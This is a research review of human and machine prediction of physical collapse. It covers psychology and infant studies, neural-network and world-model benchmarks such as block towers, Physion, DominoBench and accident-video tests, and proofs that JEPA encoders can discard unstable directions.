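People also seem to allow for the disturbance that the removal would cause. The model fitted worse without the upward push than without the errors in position. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers acknowledge that each kind of noise in the model probably also stands in for other kinds they left out.

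In one tower, people gave the white block a 53% chance of falling but rated the black block's responsibility at only 18 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people assign less responsibility when the fall would come at the end of a long chain of other blocks. If so, a person might foresee the vase's fall but not fully see pulling the book as its cause. However, one tower is very weak evidence for this.

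Zhou and colleagues point out that putting the removed block back usually doesn't restore a collapsed tower. They did not ask participants whether a collapse could be undone, and no participant moved a block. The 2022 preprint of *Mental Jenga* leaves for future work tasks in which people make a tower sturdier or remove the block most likely to bring it down.

The 2025 study *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* suggests that people may consider disturbances even when judging only whether a stack will stand, with no cube removed. Thirty-three people judged 300 pairs of stacked cubes, each shown from three angles. The upper cube stays up as long as its centre is over the lower one, so the safe positions for its centre form a square. Most people's safe area looked more like a smaller square turned by 45 degrees, because they distrusted cubes near a corner. The researchers suggest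 that people think about what a knock would do, and a cube near a corner can topple in more directions.

Ordinary noise would produce part of this pattern. With the same numbers as for the overhanging block, a cube near the middle of one edge falls in about 32% of simulations, while a cube near a corner, equally close to two edges, falls in about 52%. But this noise would only round off the square's corners, not turn the square. The study shows the pattern in maps for each person but gives no statistic comparing the turned square with simpler shapes.

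### Prediction and danger in the brain

Brain imaging suggests that people predict falls without being asked to, and that the regions involved do not track danger in general. In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues scanned people who watched block towers and judged either which way each tower would fall or whether it had more blue or yellow blocks. A set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, which researchers now call the Physics Network, responded more strongly to the question about falling. According to *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, these regions also carry information about how heavy an object is, whether people see it splash into water, land on a pillow or get pushed by a blast of air.

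In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* (2022), Pramod, Cohen and colleagues showed 13 people photographs of objects that were stable or about to fall, people in stable or precarious positions, and people who were safe or in peril from an animal. The participants only had to notice when a picture repeated. In the Physics Network, the pattern of activity for unstable objects resembled the pattern for unstable people. Activity in regions that recognise objects differed between stable and unstable scenes within each kind of picture, but the difference did not carry over from objects to people.

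The Physics Network also responded more strongly to unstable scenes. This is expected if the network runs simulations, because there is more to simulate when something is about to move, but Pramod and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Interest alone is unlikely to explain the stronger response. People found the unstable scenes more interesting, but they also found scenes of animals in peril more interesting than scenes of safe animals, and the network did not respond differently to those two kinds of scene.

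The animal pictures matter most for the question of damage. A person facing a dangerous animal is in greater danger than a wineglass near the edge of a table, yet the network distinguished only the physical cases. So it seems to represent that something is about to fall, and the judgment that the fall is bad would have to come from elsewhere in the brain. One visual region did respond in a similar pattern to people in peril from animals and people about to fall. Pramod and colleagues had not predicted this, and it could reflect either danger or similar body shapes.

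The programme for the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 symposium *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* describes later evidence that the network encodes predicted future states, responds to sounds and language as well as pictures, and is at least partly separate from neighbouring regions that support general reasoning. Researchers still don't know whether physical reasoning depends on these regions, and Pramod and colleagues left open whether people use them to predict the results of their own actions. At the same symposium, Kelsey Allen presented work on video-game puzzles in which people's predictions guided which solutions they tried. People used model-based foresight to reach a goal in these puzzles, but there was nothing valuable in the way that they had to avoid damaging.

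Differences between individuals also point to a special ability for physical prediction. Mitko and Fischer (2020), in *When it all falls down*, tested 100 people on 48 unstable towers, spatial skill and working memory. People with better spatial skills tended to do better on the towers, but spatial skill and working memory left much of the reliable variation unexplained. The follow-up, *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, gave about 70 people five tasks, including predicting whether a ball rolling down a ramp would knock an object off a platform and judging a canister's weight from watching someone lift it. Pairwise correlations between the tasks ranged from about 0.22 to 0.54, and spatial skill and working memory could not account for what the tasks had in common.

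An ability this general would help someone foresee damage in an arrangement they had never seen. Neither study measured whether people who predict well also break fewer things.

### Infants watching someone else's risk

Infants expect unsupported objects to fall long before they can be taught to handle things carefully. Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon reported in 1993 that infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. In earlier work by Baillargeon and colleagues, infants of six and a half months also looked longer when a box stayed up with only 15% of its base on a support, but those of five and a half months did not.

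Looking longer at one event than at another shows that infants can tell the two apart and, if the controls are good, that they found one of them unexpected. It doesn't show how they formed the expectation or whether they would care if a box fell.

Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, came closer to testing whether a fall matters. They showed infants cartoons of a character jumping over trenches that varied only in depth. The jumps were identical and always succeeded, so if infants responded to the depth, they had to be responding to a fall that never happened.

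In one experiment, the character faced a shallow and a deep trench with a similar companion behind each. Thirty 13-month-olds looked for an average of 26.5 seconds when it jumped the deep trench and 21.6 seconds when it jumped the shallow one, as if they had expected the safer choice. When a star hovered over each trench instead, infants looked longer at the shallow one, so a fascination with deep trenches would not explain the result. But the 30 infants had first seen a ball shatter in deeper trenches, so they might just have linked depth with breaking. The researchers repeated the experiment with 42 infants and a soft ball that returned to its original shape, and found nearly the same difference (22.4 against 17.6 seconds).

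Another experiment tested whether infants infer what a character values from the risks it takes. The character jumped a medium-depth trench to reach one companion but would jump only a shallow one to reach the other. Once the trenches were gone, 32 infants looked about three seconds longer if the character chose the companion it had risked less to reach.

Longer looking could also mean that infants were watching a risky jump more closely, without expecting anything in particular. Liu, Pepe and colleagues argue against this, noting that infants paid equal attention to deep and shallow trenches when the character had no choice between them. They concede that nobody has tested whether infants see breaking or bending as bad. The experiments also concern harm to the jumper, which an infant might understand long before seeing anything wrong with a broken vase.

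The researchers propose two ways in which infants might represent the danger. In the simpler one, the value of an action is

$$U = R - C - D,$$

where $R$ is the reward of reaching the goal, $C$ the effort, and $D$ a danger attached directly to actions of that sort. In the richer one, the infant considers the states $S_i$ that action $A$ could lead to:

$$U = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,R(S_i) - C.$$

The two robots at the shelf differ in nearly the same way. An infant using the simpler formula treats jumping over deep holes as bad in itself, much like a robot that has learned to avoid a penalised action, while one using the richer formula predicts a possible fall and assigns it a low value.

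If the goal is worth 10, the effort is worth −1, and one jump in ten fails, then a jump over the deep trench, where a fall is worth −50, is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 3. If a fall into the shallow trench is worth −5, that jump is worth 7.5. The simpler formula could reproduce both results with a suitable $D$ for each depth, so the looking times are consistent with both formulas. A test with a safety net across the deep trench could distinguish them, because the richer formula would immediately make the jump acceptable, while the simpler one would need a new value of $D$ for trenches with nets. Both formulas have to be given how bad a fall is, either as $D$ or as the −50.

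In *Look before you leap*, adults similarly expected other people to minimise danger but accept more of it for a larger reward.

### How a fall comes to matter

Ten-month-old infants passed one version of the trench test and failed two others, although by that age they expect unsupported objects to fall. Liu, Pepe and colleagues suggest that what changes around the first birthday may be the infants' experience of moving about, or the way caregivers react when the infants get into trouble.

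In 2013, Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph reported that 12-month-olds who were experienced crawlers refused to crawl over a dangerous real drop-off, while infants of the same age who had just begun to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge and were caught by a researcher. The new walkers could presumably see the drop as well as the crawlers could, but they seem to have lacked experience of what their bodies could manage upright. Their mistake may therefore have been a failure to predict the fall as much as a lack of caution.

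Caregivers' faces work more like a signal of how bad an outcome would be. In 1985, James Sorce and colleagues placed one-year-olds on a glass-topped table above an apparent drop, shallow enough to leave them unsure. Of the infants whose mothers looked happy, 14 of 19 crossed, but none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did. The mother's expression changed what the infants did, even though none of them fell or learned anything new about glass or gravity.

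Evolution can supply some aversions before an animal has much experience. Chicks and newborn goats, for example, avoid an apparent cliff within about a day of hatching or birth. People still have to learn what is fragile, what is expensive and what belongs to whom, and they start early. Federico Rossano and colleagues found in 2011 that two-year-olds protested when a puppet took or threw away their own things, and that three-year-olds also protested on behalf of someone else.

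Danger may also affect adults' predictions about balance. In experiments by Samuel and Kerzel, described in the cube-stacking study, people were more cautious about wide shapes than narrow ones, possibly because a wide shape looks heavier and would do more harm if it fell. Nobody varied the harm separately from the shape, so this explanation is a guess.

People therefore probably do rely on what they have learned about which outcomes are bad, but this knowledge is fairly general. Someone who has never pulled a book from under a vase may have dropped a cup, seen a parent wince, and learned that other people's things matter. They can then apply those lessons to the vase by predicting that it would fall. If so, a fair comparison with people would give the machine some general information about what people value, since people have never been shown to avoid damage when they know only their task.

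### Side effects that people miss

The shelf is also an easy case for people, because the damage is visible, happens within a second and involves only a few objects. People do much worse when consequences are slow or depend on many connected causes.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this with computer simulations. In one, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen, with almost unlimited powers. Some did well, but others left the town worse off. The less successful mayors tended to jump from one problem to the next and seldom checked the effects of their earlier decisions. In another simulation, participants governed a farming region called Tanaland. Most of them improved the food supply and medical care, but the population then outgrew the food supply and famine followed. They wanted to help, and anyone would have recognised a famine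 as bad, so they failed mainly because they didn't predict it.

John Sterman, who studies how people manage complex systems, found similar errors in a much simpler setting. The level of water in a bathtub follows the rule

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}.$$

If a bathtub takes in 10 litres a minute and drains 5, cutting the inflow to 8 still leaves it filling by 3 litres a minute. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a problem with the same structure. The students read a short description of carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere, then sketched the emissions that would stabilise its level. Nearly two-thirds drew emissions that always stayed above the rate of removal, so the level would keep rising.

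## Tests of whether learned models predict collapse

In 2016, several groups of researchers trained neural networks to tell from a picture whether a stack of blocks would fall. The networks often did better than people on stacks like those in their training images, and much worse on stacks that looked different. Models have since become far more general, but they still often fail to predict collapses in unfamiliar scenes. The tests in this section measure only prediction. A model gives an answer or generates a video, and its score doesn't depend on whether it treats the collapse as bad or acts to prevent it.

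### Early networks trained on block towers

Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, used a video game engine to simulate 180,000 towers of two to four blocks. They trained networks to predict whether a tower would fall from one image taken before anything moved. Their best network, PhysNet, correctly predicted the outcome for 89.1% of new rendered towers and clearly beat the 10 people they tested. On photographs of real wooden blocks it was right 66.7% of the time, about as often as people. Earlier training on ordinary photographs raised a similar network's score on the real blocks from 59.2% to 69.0%, but its score on rendered towers was 86.5% either way.

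*Visual Stability Prediction and Its Application to Manipulation* (Li, Leonardis and Fritz, 2016) used larger towers, with 4 to 14 blocks, and compared a network with eight people. On the simplest towers the network scored 91.7% and people 79.1%. On the hardest ones, with 14 blocks of varying sizes stacked several deep, both scored about 60%. On photographs, the network did no better than guessing until the researchers reduced all the images to silhouettes. It then correctly judged 78.6% of the possible positions for a new block on six real structures. This suggests that colours and lighting had caused much of its difficulty with photographs.

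*ShapeStacks* (Groth, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) introduced 20,000 simulated stacks, some with shapes other than cubes. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), the paper's best network predicted collapse with 77.7% accuracy on rendered scenes with only cubes and 84.9% when cylinders and spheres were included. On photographs of stacked cubes, the version trained only on cubes did better, scoring 74.7% against 66.3%.

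In *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) compared deep neural networks with the intuitive physics engine as explanations of human judgment. They trained the networks on 200,000 images of four-block towers, then tested them on towers of three or five blocks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks |
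|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5 | 68.5 | 59.0 |
| Noisy simulation | 72.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Best network | 51.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, people found three blocks easier than four, but the network dropped to chance. Lerer and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they left three-block or four-block towers out of training, and their networks still did about as well as people. This may be because their networks had trained on two other heights. The simulation in Zhang and colleagues' comparison also had an advantage, because programmers had written its physics and extended its vision system to handle different numbers of blocks.

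### Predicting contact from a latent state

PhysNet learned from towers labeled with their outcomes, whereas world models mostly learn from video without such labels. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, learns by predicting latent states for hidden parts of a video instead of pixels. Researchers usually test whether those latent states contain information about a coming collapse by leaving the model unchanged and training a small extra network, called a probe, to predict the outcome from them.

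In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (September 2026) tested learned models on Physion, a 2021 benchmark of simulated videos. Physion has eight kinds of scene, and the question is always whether two marked objects will touch. The models received eight frames covering about a second and a half, roughly what people had seen. The researchers trained the models' probes on about 8,000 labelled videos. About 100 people had judged each of the 1,200 test videos.

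| Kind of scene | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | 80.3% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 70.6% | 80.3% |
| Dropped objects | 69.7% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 57.5% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 74.6% | 87.7% |
| All eight kinds | 73.2% | 66.9% | 74.2% |

V-JEPA 2 almost matched people overall and beat them on towers, but it did much worse on dominoes, where one fall causes the next. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, yet it came within about three points of people on towers. Still frames therefore seem to contain much of the information needed for the tower question, and a model can score well without representing how the blocks would move.

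V-JEPA 2 and people also tended to make mistakes on different videos. The majority answers of eight V-JEPA 2 probes and of people differed on 26.4% of the videos, whereas those of two random halves of the human group differed on 4.8%. The 4.8% figure is low partly because individual disagreements don't show up in the majority answer of about 50 people. But the probes agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people, so random variation between probes doesn't explain most of the gap.

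Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next. In their analysis, facts about the unseen outcome, such as the length of the causal chain, were better than visible features at predicting where models and people diverged. This correlation leaves other explanations open. The test also never ran V-JEPA 2 forward to produce a rollout. It measured what a probe trained on labelled outcomes could extract from the model, so a robot that detected collapses this way would rely on failure labels. The test videos showed the same eight kinds of scene as the training videos, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar ones.

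### Measuring surprise at impossible events

Researchers can test a model's own predictions without training a probe by measuring its surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) traces the method to the looking-time experiments with infants. The model receives the first part of a video and predicts the latent state of the rest. The researchers then encode what really happened in the rest of the video and measure how far the prediction was from it. In the notation of Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*,

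$$S(x,a) = d\big(p(f_C(x),a),\; f_T(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the video, $f_C$ encodes the part the model sees, $f_T$ encodes the part it has to predict, $p$ is the predictor, $a$ is an action (if the model takes one) and $d$ is a distance. If an impossible video produces a higher $S$ than a matching possible one, the model passes. The method assumes that the error rises because the event broke a physical rule, and not because the video was harder to predict for some other reason.

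Early results looked very good. In 2025, V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 98% on one set of such tests. *LeWorldModel* (March 2026) reported that measured surprise in a model of the same general type was consistently higher when an object jumped to a random place than when nothing unusual happened.

IntPhys 2, a benchmark from 2025, is harder because it has realistic scenes and moving cameras, and it tests rules such as that solid objects don't pass through each other. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026), every model scored between about 55% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%, even though the researchers had trained probes to tell possible from impossible videos. The results also depend heavily on the kind of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41.2% with the simplest probe and 78.4% with one that can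 combine information across frames. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored 35.3% and 60.8%. With the better probe, shuffling the frames lowered V-JEPA 2's score by more than 23 points but didn't change V-JEPA 2.1's, so the newer model's score didn't depend on the order of events.

Hristov and colleagues published the most relevant test for falling objects in November 2026. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half the videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. This made it possible to separate the ball's motion from whether that motion was possible:

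| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Testing only the opening would have made the model appear to detect unsupported objects. Hristov and colleagues also classified videos as impossible if their error exceeded a fixed threshold. This method was correct for 80.7% of videos over the opening but only 27.1% over the platform, averaging 53.9%. It also flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform. A robot that stopped whenever the error exceeded this threshold would also stop whenever it saw an object land normally on a shelf.

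The same study found that other changes to a video also affected the error. In videos from Physion++, a successor to Physion that tests hidden properties such as weight, replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually increased the error, even though nothing in the new clip moved. Shifting the colours throughout a clip reduced the error.

The latent states may still contain physical information that the error doesn't reflect. Hristov and colleagues used a simple probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos. The probe was right 57.9% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% of the time with a model trained to reconstruct pixels. This advantage is real but small, and it doesn't show that predicting latent states caused it, because the two models also differ in other ways.

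### Vision-language models asked what will fall

Vision-language models take images or videos with text and answer in words. Most have had no special training on towers, so asking one whether a stack will fall is closer to asking a person. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (August 2025) reported that no open model it tested scored above 60% on stacks from ShapeStacks.

Training helps mainly with towers like those in the training set. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (February 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to judge rendered towers. The model was 94% to 97% accurate on new towers of the same kind, depending on the training method, but only about 60% accurate on photographs of real block towers from Lerer and colleagues' dataset. PhysNet had scored 66.7% on those photographs ten years earlier. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, so its results may underestimate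 what larger ones could learn.

In July 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues came closer to the situation at the shelf with *ViSTR-Bench*. They recorded people playing Jenga and asked models whether the tower would stay up after a block came out. In another task, models saw a pile of sticks and had to say whether removing one would disturb the others.

| Task | People | Best model | Always giving the commoner answer |
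|---|---|---|---|
| Jenga tower, 117 videos | 94.4% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pile of sticks, 83 videos | 98.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |

The best model on Jenga, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, got only three more videos right than always giving the more common answer would have. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.7% with the video and 43.6% with only the text of the question, so the video didn't help it. The gap between models and people is probably larger than it would be on randomly chosen videos, because the researchers cut the clips at points where human annotators could still answer confidently and discarded questions that were easy to answer from a single frame or from common sense. Still, people found these block removals easy to judge, while models released in early 2026 did little better than guessing.

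Newer models do somewhat better on a different test. In *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) tested 30 models in November 2026 on drawings of chain reactions. In each drawing, one figure pushes a ball, which sets off a sequence of ramps, pendulums, seesaws or rows of dominoes, and the model must predict which other figures the moving objects will hit. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement by just enough to change whether one figure is hit. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw. The seesaw tips onto the figure below it if the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, but doesn't move if the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide. Claude Opus 5.5 got both drawings wrong.

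On the full set of 854 drawings, the best models, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol, were right about the deciding figure 75% of the time. Guessing, or giving the same answer for both drawings in a pair, would score 50%. The two models got both complete drawings right in about 40% of pairs. The table shows results for a smaller set of 124 drawings, on which Ferrara tested more of the newest models.

| Model | Right about the deciding figure | Both drawings fully right | Right about the deciding figure, given the calculation |
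|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 34% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 34% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 24% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 13% | 91% |

Models did much better when the prompt spelled out the relevant calculation and the quantities it needed, without giving the answer (last column). For three Claude models that Ferrara tested in more detail, pointing to the part of the scene that decides the outcome mostly helped much less, and replacing the picture with exact coordinates hardly helped. The main difficulty therefore seems to be getting from the scene to the number that decides the outcome. The comparison slightly favors the calculation prompt, because it included speeds, which a still picture can't show.

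Ferrara did not test people. They might do poorly too, since the drawings show scenes close to a tipping point, where noisy simulation is least reliable. DominoBench therefore can't establish that these models predict collapses worse than people do, but it does show that the models often miss a small change that decides the outcome. Whether a vase near the edge of a stack falls could easily depend on such a change.

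### Video generators that leave out the accident

Some developers use video generators as world models by giving them a picture and an instruction and treating the resulting video as a rollout. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such videos follow the whole chain from a hazardous setting to a risky operation to a severe outcome. Its 909 cases are built from accident reports and safety guidance. In one source, someone tips frozen shrimp into a pot of oil at about 175 °C. The ice turns to steam, and the oil splashes violently and may catch fire.

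For each case, a generator received a picture of the scene before the accident and an instruction describing only the robot's actions, then produced eight videos. Trained annotators checked whether each video preserved the dangerous conditions, whether the robot carried out the risky action, and how well the outcome matched the documented accident in type and severity. The researchers kept the best of the eight videos, so the results are somewhat optimistic. They accessed the strongest system, Google's Veo 3.1, in May 2026.

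| Generator | Scene and action correct | Accident also correct | Success over all 909 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 515 | 121 | 13.3% |
| Sora 2 | 387 | 67 | 7.4% |
| Wan2.5 | 330 | 0 | 0% |
| SkyReels-V2 | 283 | 0 | 0% |
| WoW-1 | 242 | 0 | 0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 229 | 0 | 0% |

Even when Veo 3.1 got the scene and the action right, it produced the documented accident in only 23.5% of cases. Its average score for the outcome was also low in the 105 cases about falls and mechanical impacts, at 0.24 out of 1.

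The same risky action doesn't always cause an accident, so a harmless video could sometimes be a reasonable prediction. To check whether the scoring was too narrow, two new annotators watched the 1,385 videos that had the right scene and action but scored zero for the outcome. Only 8.5% showed some other plausible hazard, and in the rest nothing bad happened. The clips lasted five to eight seconds, so some may have ended before a hazard could appear. The documented hazards would start within three seconds in 94% of cases, but Lai and colleagues did not measure how much time each video had left after the risky action.

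The generators could draw most of the accidents when asked. Lai and colleagues added the outcome to the instruction in 200 cases, and each system showed it in 84% to 94.5% of them. This test used a more lenient standard than the main one, but the difference in results is too large for drawing skill to explain most of the failures. The generators may have failed to predict the accident, or safety training may have taught them to avoid showing one. Sora 2, for instance, refused 42% of all requests. The three systems that ran on the researchers' own computers had no outside filter and still scored zero, though their training could have had the same effect as a filter.

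In another test, the researchers wrote safe versions of 72 risky cases by changing one condition, such as thawing and drying the food before it goes into the oil. Among the pairs in which Veo 3.1 got both scenes and actions right, it showed a severe outcome in 23.5% of the risky versions and 2.9% of the safe ones. For Sora 2, the figures were 17.3% and 1.9%. Both models' videos therefore depended on what made the situation dangerous, although most of the risky versions still ended harmlessly.

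Nobody asked people to predict the same accidents, so there is no human score. Three safety experts did review 300 of the cases, and judged by majority vote that 92.7% gave enough information to assess the risk. All six systems produce a finished clip from one instruction, so the results may not carry over to interactive generated worlds such as Google DeepMind's Genie models, where a user can keep acting while the scene unfolds.

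### What a single accuracy figure hides

Two models could both answer 70% of questions about collapses correctly but differ in how confident they are in their wrong answers. If a model has low confidence in most of its wrong answers, a robot using it could slow down or ask for help in those cases. The robot would get no warning from a model that is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

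In DominoBench, the models gave the probability that each figure would be hit. The four Claude models that completed the full set put the deciding figure's probability at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, in 63% to 76% of drawings. If those probabilities had been accurate, these confident answers would have been right at least 80% of the time, but they were right 59% to 63% of the time. The GPT models' confident answers were right 59% to 76% of the time. When the prompt included the calculation, the Claude models' confident answers were right 83% to 90% of the time. High confidence about an unfamiliar scene is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, unless it also has the right calculation. PhysNet was somewhat better at showing uncertainty. On photographs, its predictions of where the blocks would land often spread over a wide area.

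The direction of a model's mistakes matters as well. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, people were right about 92.9% of the unstable four-block towers but only 38.0% of the stable ones, for an average of 65.5%. Imagine a second predictor with the same average but the opposite bias, so that it recognises 92.9% of stable towers and only 38.0% of unstable ones. Suppose 100 towers are half stable and half unstable, and that missing a collapse is 20 times as bad as taking apart a stable tower for nothing. The expected costs are

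$$\text{people: } 50(0.62 \times 1 + 0.071 \times 20) = 102,$$
$$\text{opposite bias: } 50(0.071 \times 1 + 0.62 \times 20) \approx 624.$$

The second predictor does about six times as much damage with exactly the same accuracy.

The networks in that study had no strong bias either way. The best one correctly classified 94.5% of stable towers and 94.7% of unstable ones, so on familiar images it made fewer of both kinds of mistake than people did. On unfamiliar images, a model's mistakes may not be cautious ones. PhysNet predicted too few collapses on photographs, probably because the real blocks behaved differently from the simulated ones. The network built by Li, Leonardis and Fritz made the opposite mistake on one real structure and rejected every position for a new block, including the safe ones. The video generators were heavily biased towards harmless outcomes. In the Jenga test, eleven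 models scored exactly 35.0%, which is what a model would get by giving the rarer answer every time, and this suggests a fixed habit of answering more than a judgement about the tower.

Most of these tests also never vary the action. The early networks saw towers that nobody touched, and in DominoBench the same figure always pushes the ball. A model can do well by learning what usually happens next. If people in its training videos nearly always take the vase off the stack before pulling out a book, the model might predict an intact vase no matter what the robot's arm does. It would be right about almost every recording but would fail to predict that the sideways pull breaks the vase.

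To detect this, researchers can keep the scene the same and change only the action. Hristov and colleagues ran a similar test on three world models that take actions as input. They kept the observed outcome fixed and gave each model the correct action, no action or the reverse of the correct action. The wrong actions increased the prediction error in all three models, so the models did use the action. However, a change of colour also increased the error, and the tasks involved moving between two rooms or pushing a flat T-shaped block, where nothing could fall or break. The matched pairs by Lai and colleagues did involve damage, but they changed the condition of the scene and kept the robot's action the same.

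## Mathematical results on what accurate prediction guarantees

In the tests above, models often failed because they predicted the wrong thing, which better training could fix. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 bear on what perfect predictions would guarantee. A world model can predict its own latent states without error and still hold no information about whether a stack is tilting. Agents that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how their world works, but the proof covers only worlds in which every change is reversible. Even a complete and exact model of a room would not show which changes its owner wants.

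### Predicting perfectly without the tilt

Many recent world models, including LeWorldModel, are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). They predict the latent state that their own encoder will produce from the next image. Because the encoder produces the prediction targets, it could make every prediction correct by giving all images the same latent state. Developers prevent this collapse by adding a training term such as SIGReg, which pushes the latent states toward a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution.

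Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, proved that this is not always enough. They studied linear systems, which in simplified notation follow

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t, \qquad z_t = F x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the true state, $a_t$ the action and $z_t$ the latent state. The matrix $F$ stands for the camera and the encoder together. A direction $v$ is unstable if a small deviation along it grows by itself, which means that $Av = \lambda v$ with $|\lambda| > 1$. A pole balanced on its end has an unstable direction.

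Their first lemma concerns a controller that receives only the latent states. Suppose that the actions can steady the system at all and that the images contain its full state. Then the controller can steady the system if and only if no nonzero $v$ satisfies

$$Av = \lambda v, \qquad Fv = 0, \qquad |\lambda| \ge 1.$$

The encoder's output must change with deviations in every direction in which they grow or persist. If it doesn't change along one such direction $v$, two starting states that differ only by $v$ produce the same latent states, so the controller takes the same actions in both cases. The difference between the states after $t$ steps is $\lambda^t v$, which never shrinks, so the controller cannot bring both to rest.

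The second lemma says that there exist unstable systems and training data for which an encoder discards every such direction and still reaches the lowest possible loss. In symbols, the prediction loss and the SIGReg term are both at their minimum while

$$\Phi_{\ge 1} \subseteq \ker(F),$$

where $\Phi_{\ge 1}$ contains all the directions with $|\lambda| \ge 1$, and $\ker(F)$ contains everything the encoder maps to zero. The proof constructs such an encoder. It keeps only the part of the state that settles down by itself, and it can predict that part exactly because the unstable part has no influence on it.

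Suppose two numbers describe a stack on a shelf, its tilt $\theta$ and its position $p$, and a push $a$ affects both:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1.2\,\theta_t + a_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t + a_t.$$

An encoder that keeps only the position can predict its next latent state perfectly, because $p_{t+1}$ depends only on $p_t$ and the push. If the positions in the data are normally distributed, the encoder can also satisfy SIGReg by rescaling them. If the stack starts with a tilt of 0.01 and nobody touches it, the tilt grows to $0.01 \times 1.2^{20} \approx 0.38$ after 20 steps, but every rollout of the model shows a stack coming to rest. An encoder that kept the tilt could predict equally well, so training to reduce prediction error does not favor that encoder.

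The lemma proves only that this can happen. Toso and colleagues also trained models on a small system much like this one, and those trained with the standard recipe learned a badly misaligned unstable direction. The starting states in their data varied 30 times as much along the stable direction as along the unstable one. They chose this imbalance because a policy that avoids catastrophic failures rarely produces the large deviations that would reveal an unstable direction. The same problem could affect a household robot, since recordings made by careful operators contain few falling stacks.

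*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate evidence of the problem in a trained model, LeWorldModel, on a task of moving between two rooms. It tested whether actions with very different physical effects also led to very different predicted changes in the latent state. The rank correlation was only 0.35. The paper's own training method, which also makes the model identify the action taken, raised it to 0.53. The paper suggests that training tends to favour lasting visual features because they reduce the prediction error more directly than the effects of actions do.

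### Recovering the actions

The remedy that Toso and colleagues propose is to make the model work out, from the first and last latent states of a short sequence, which actions came in between. In the example with the stack, the position after two pushes is

$$p_2 = 0.25\,p_0 + 0.5\,a_0 + a_1.$$

A push of 2 followed by no push moves the position by 1, and so does no push followed by a push of 1, so the position alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The tilt after two pushes is $1.44\,\theta_0 + 1.2\,a_0 + a_1$, so the first sequence adds 2.4 to it and the second adds 1. An encoder must therefore keep the tilt as well if both pushes are to be recoverable.

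Their theorem generalises this. If the training data contain sufficiently varied actions, and a linear decoder recovers all $H$ actions exactly, then

$$\ker(F) \cap \mathcal{R}_H = \{0\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_H$ contains every direction in which the actions can move the system within $H$ steps. The encoder cannot have discarded any of them. A second theorem shows that over longer sequences the unstable directions increasingly dominate the traces that actions leave. Nine steps after a push of 1, its effect on the tilt has grown to about 5.2, while its effect on the position has shrunk to about 0.002.

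In practice the recovery is never exact, so experiments are needed to measure how much the remedy helps. Toso and colleagues trained models to balance a simulated pole on a cart. A simple feedback controller built on the latent state succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard recipe and in all ten with the remedy. But planners that compared or improved whole action sequences succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials without the remedy. The standard latent state must therefore have kept usable information about the pole, even though the simple controller could not use it. This information was easy to encode because the encoder received the measured state of the cart and pole along with the images.

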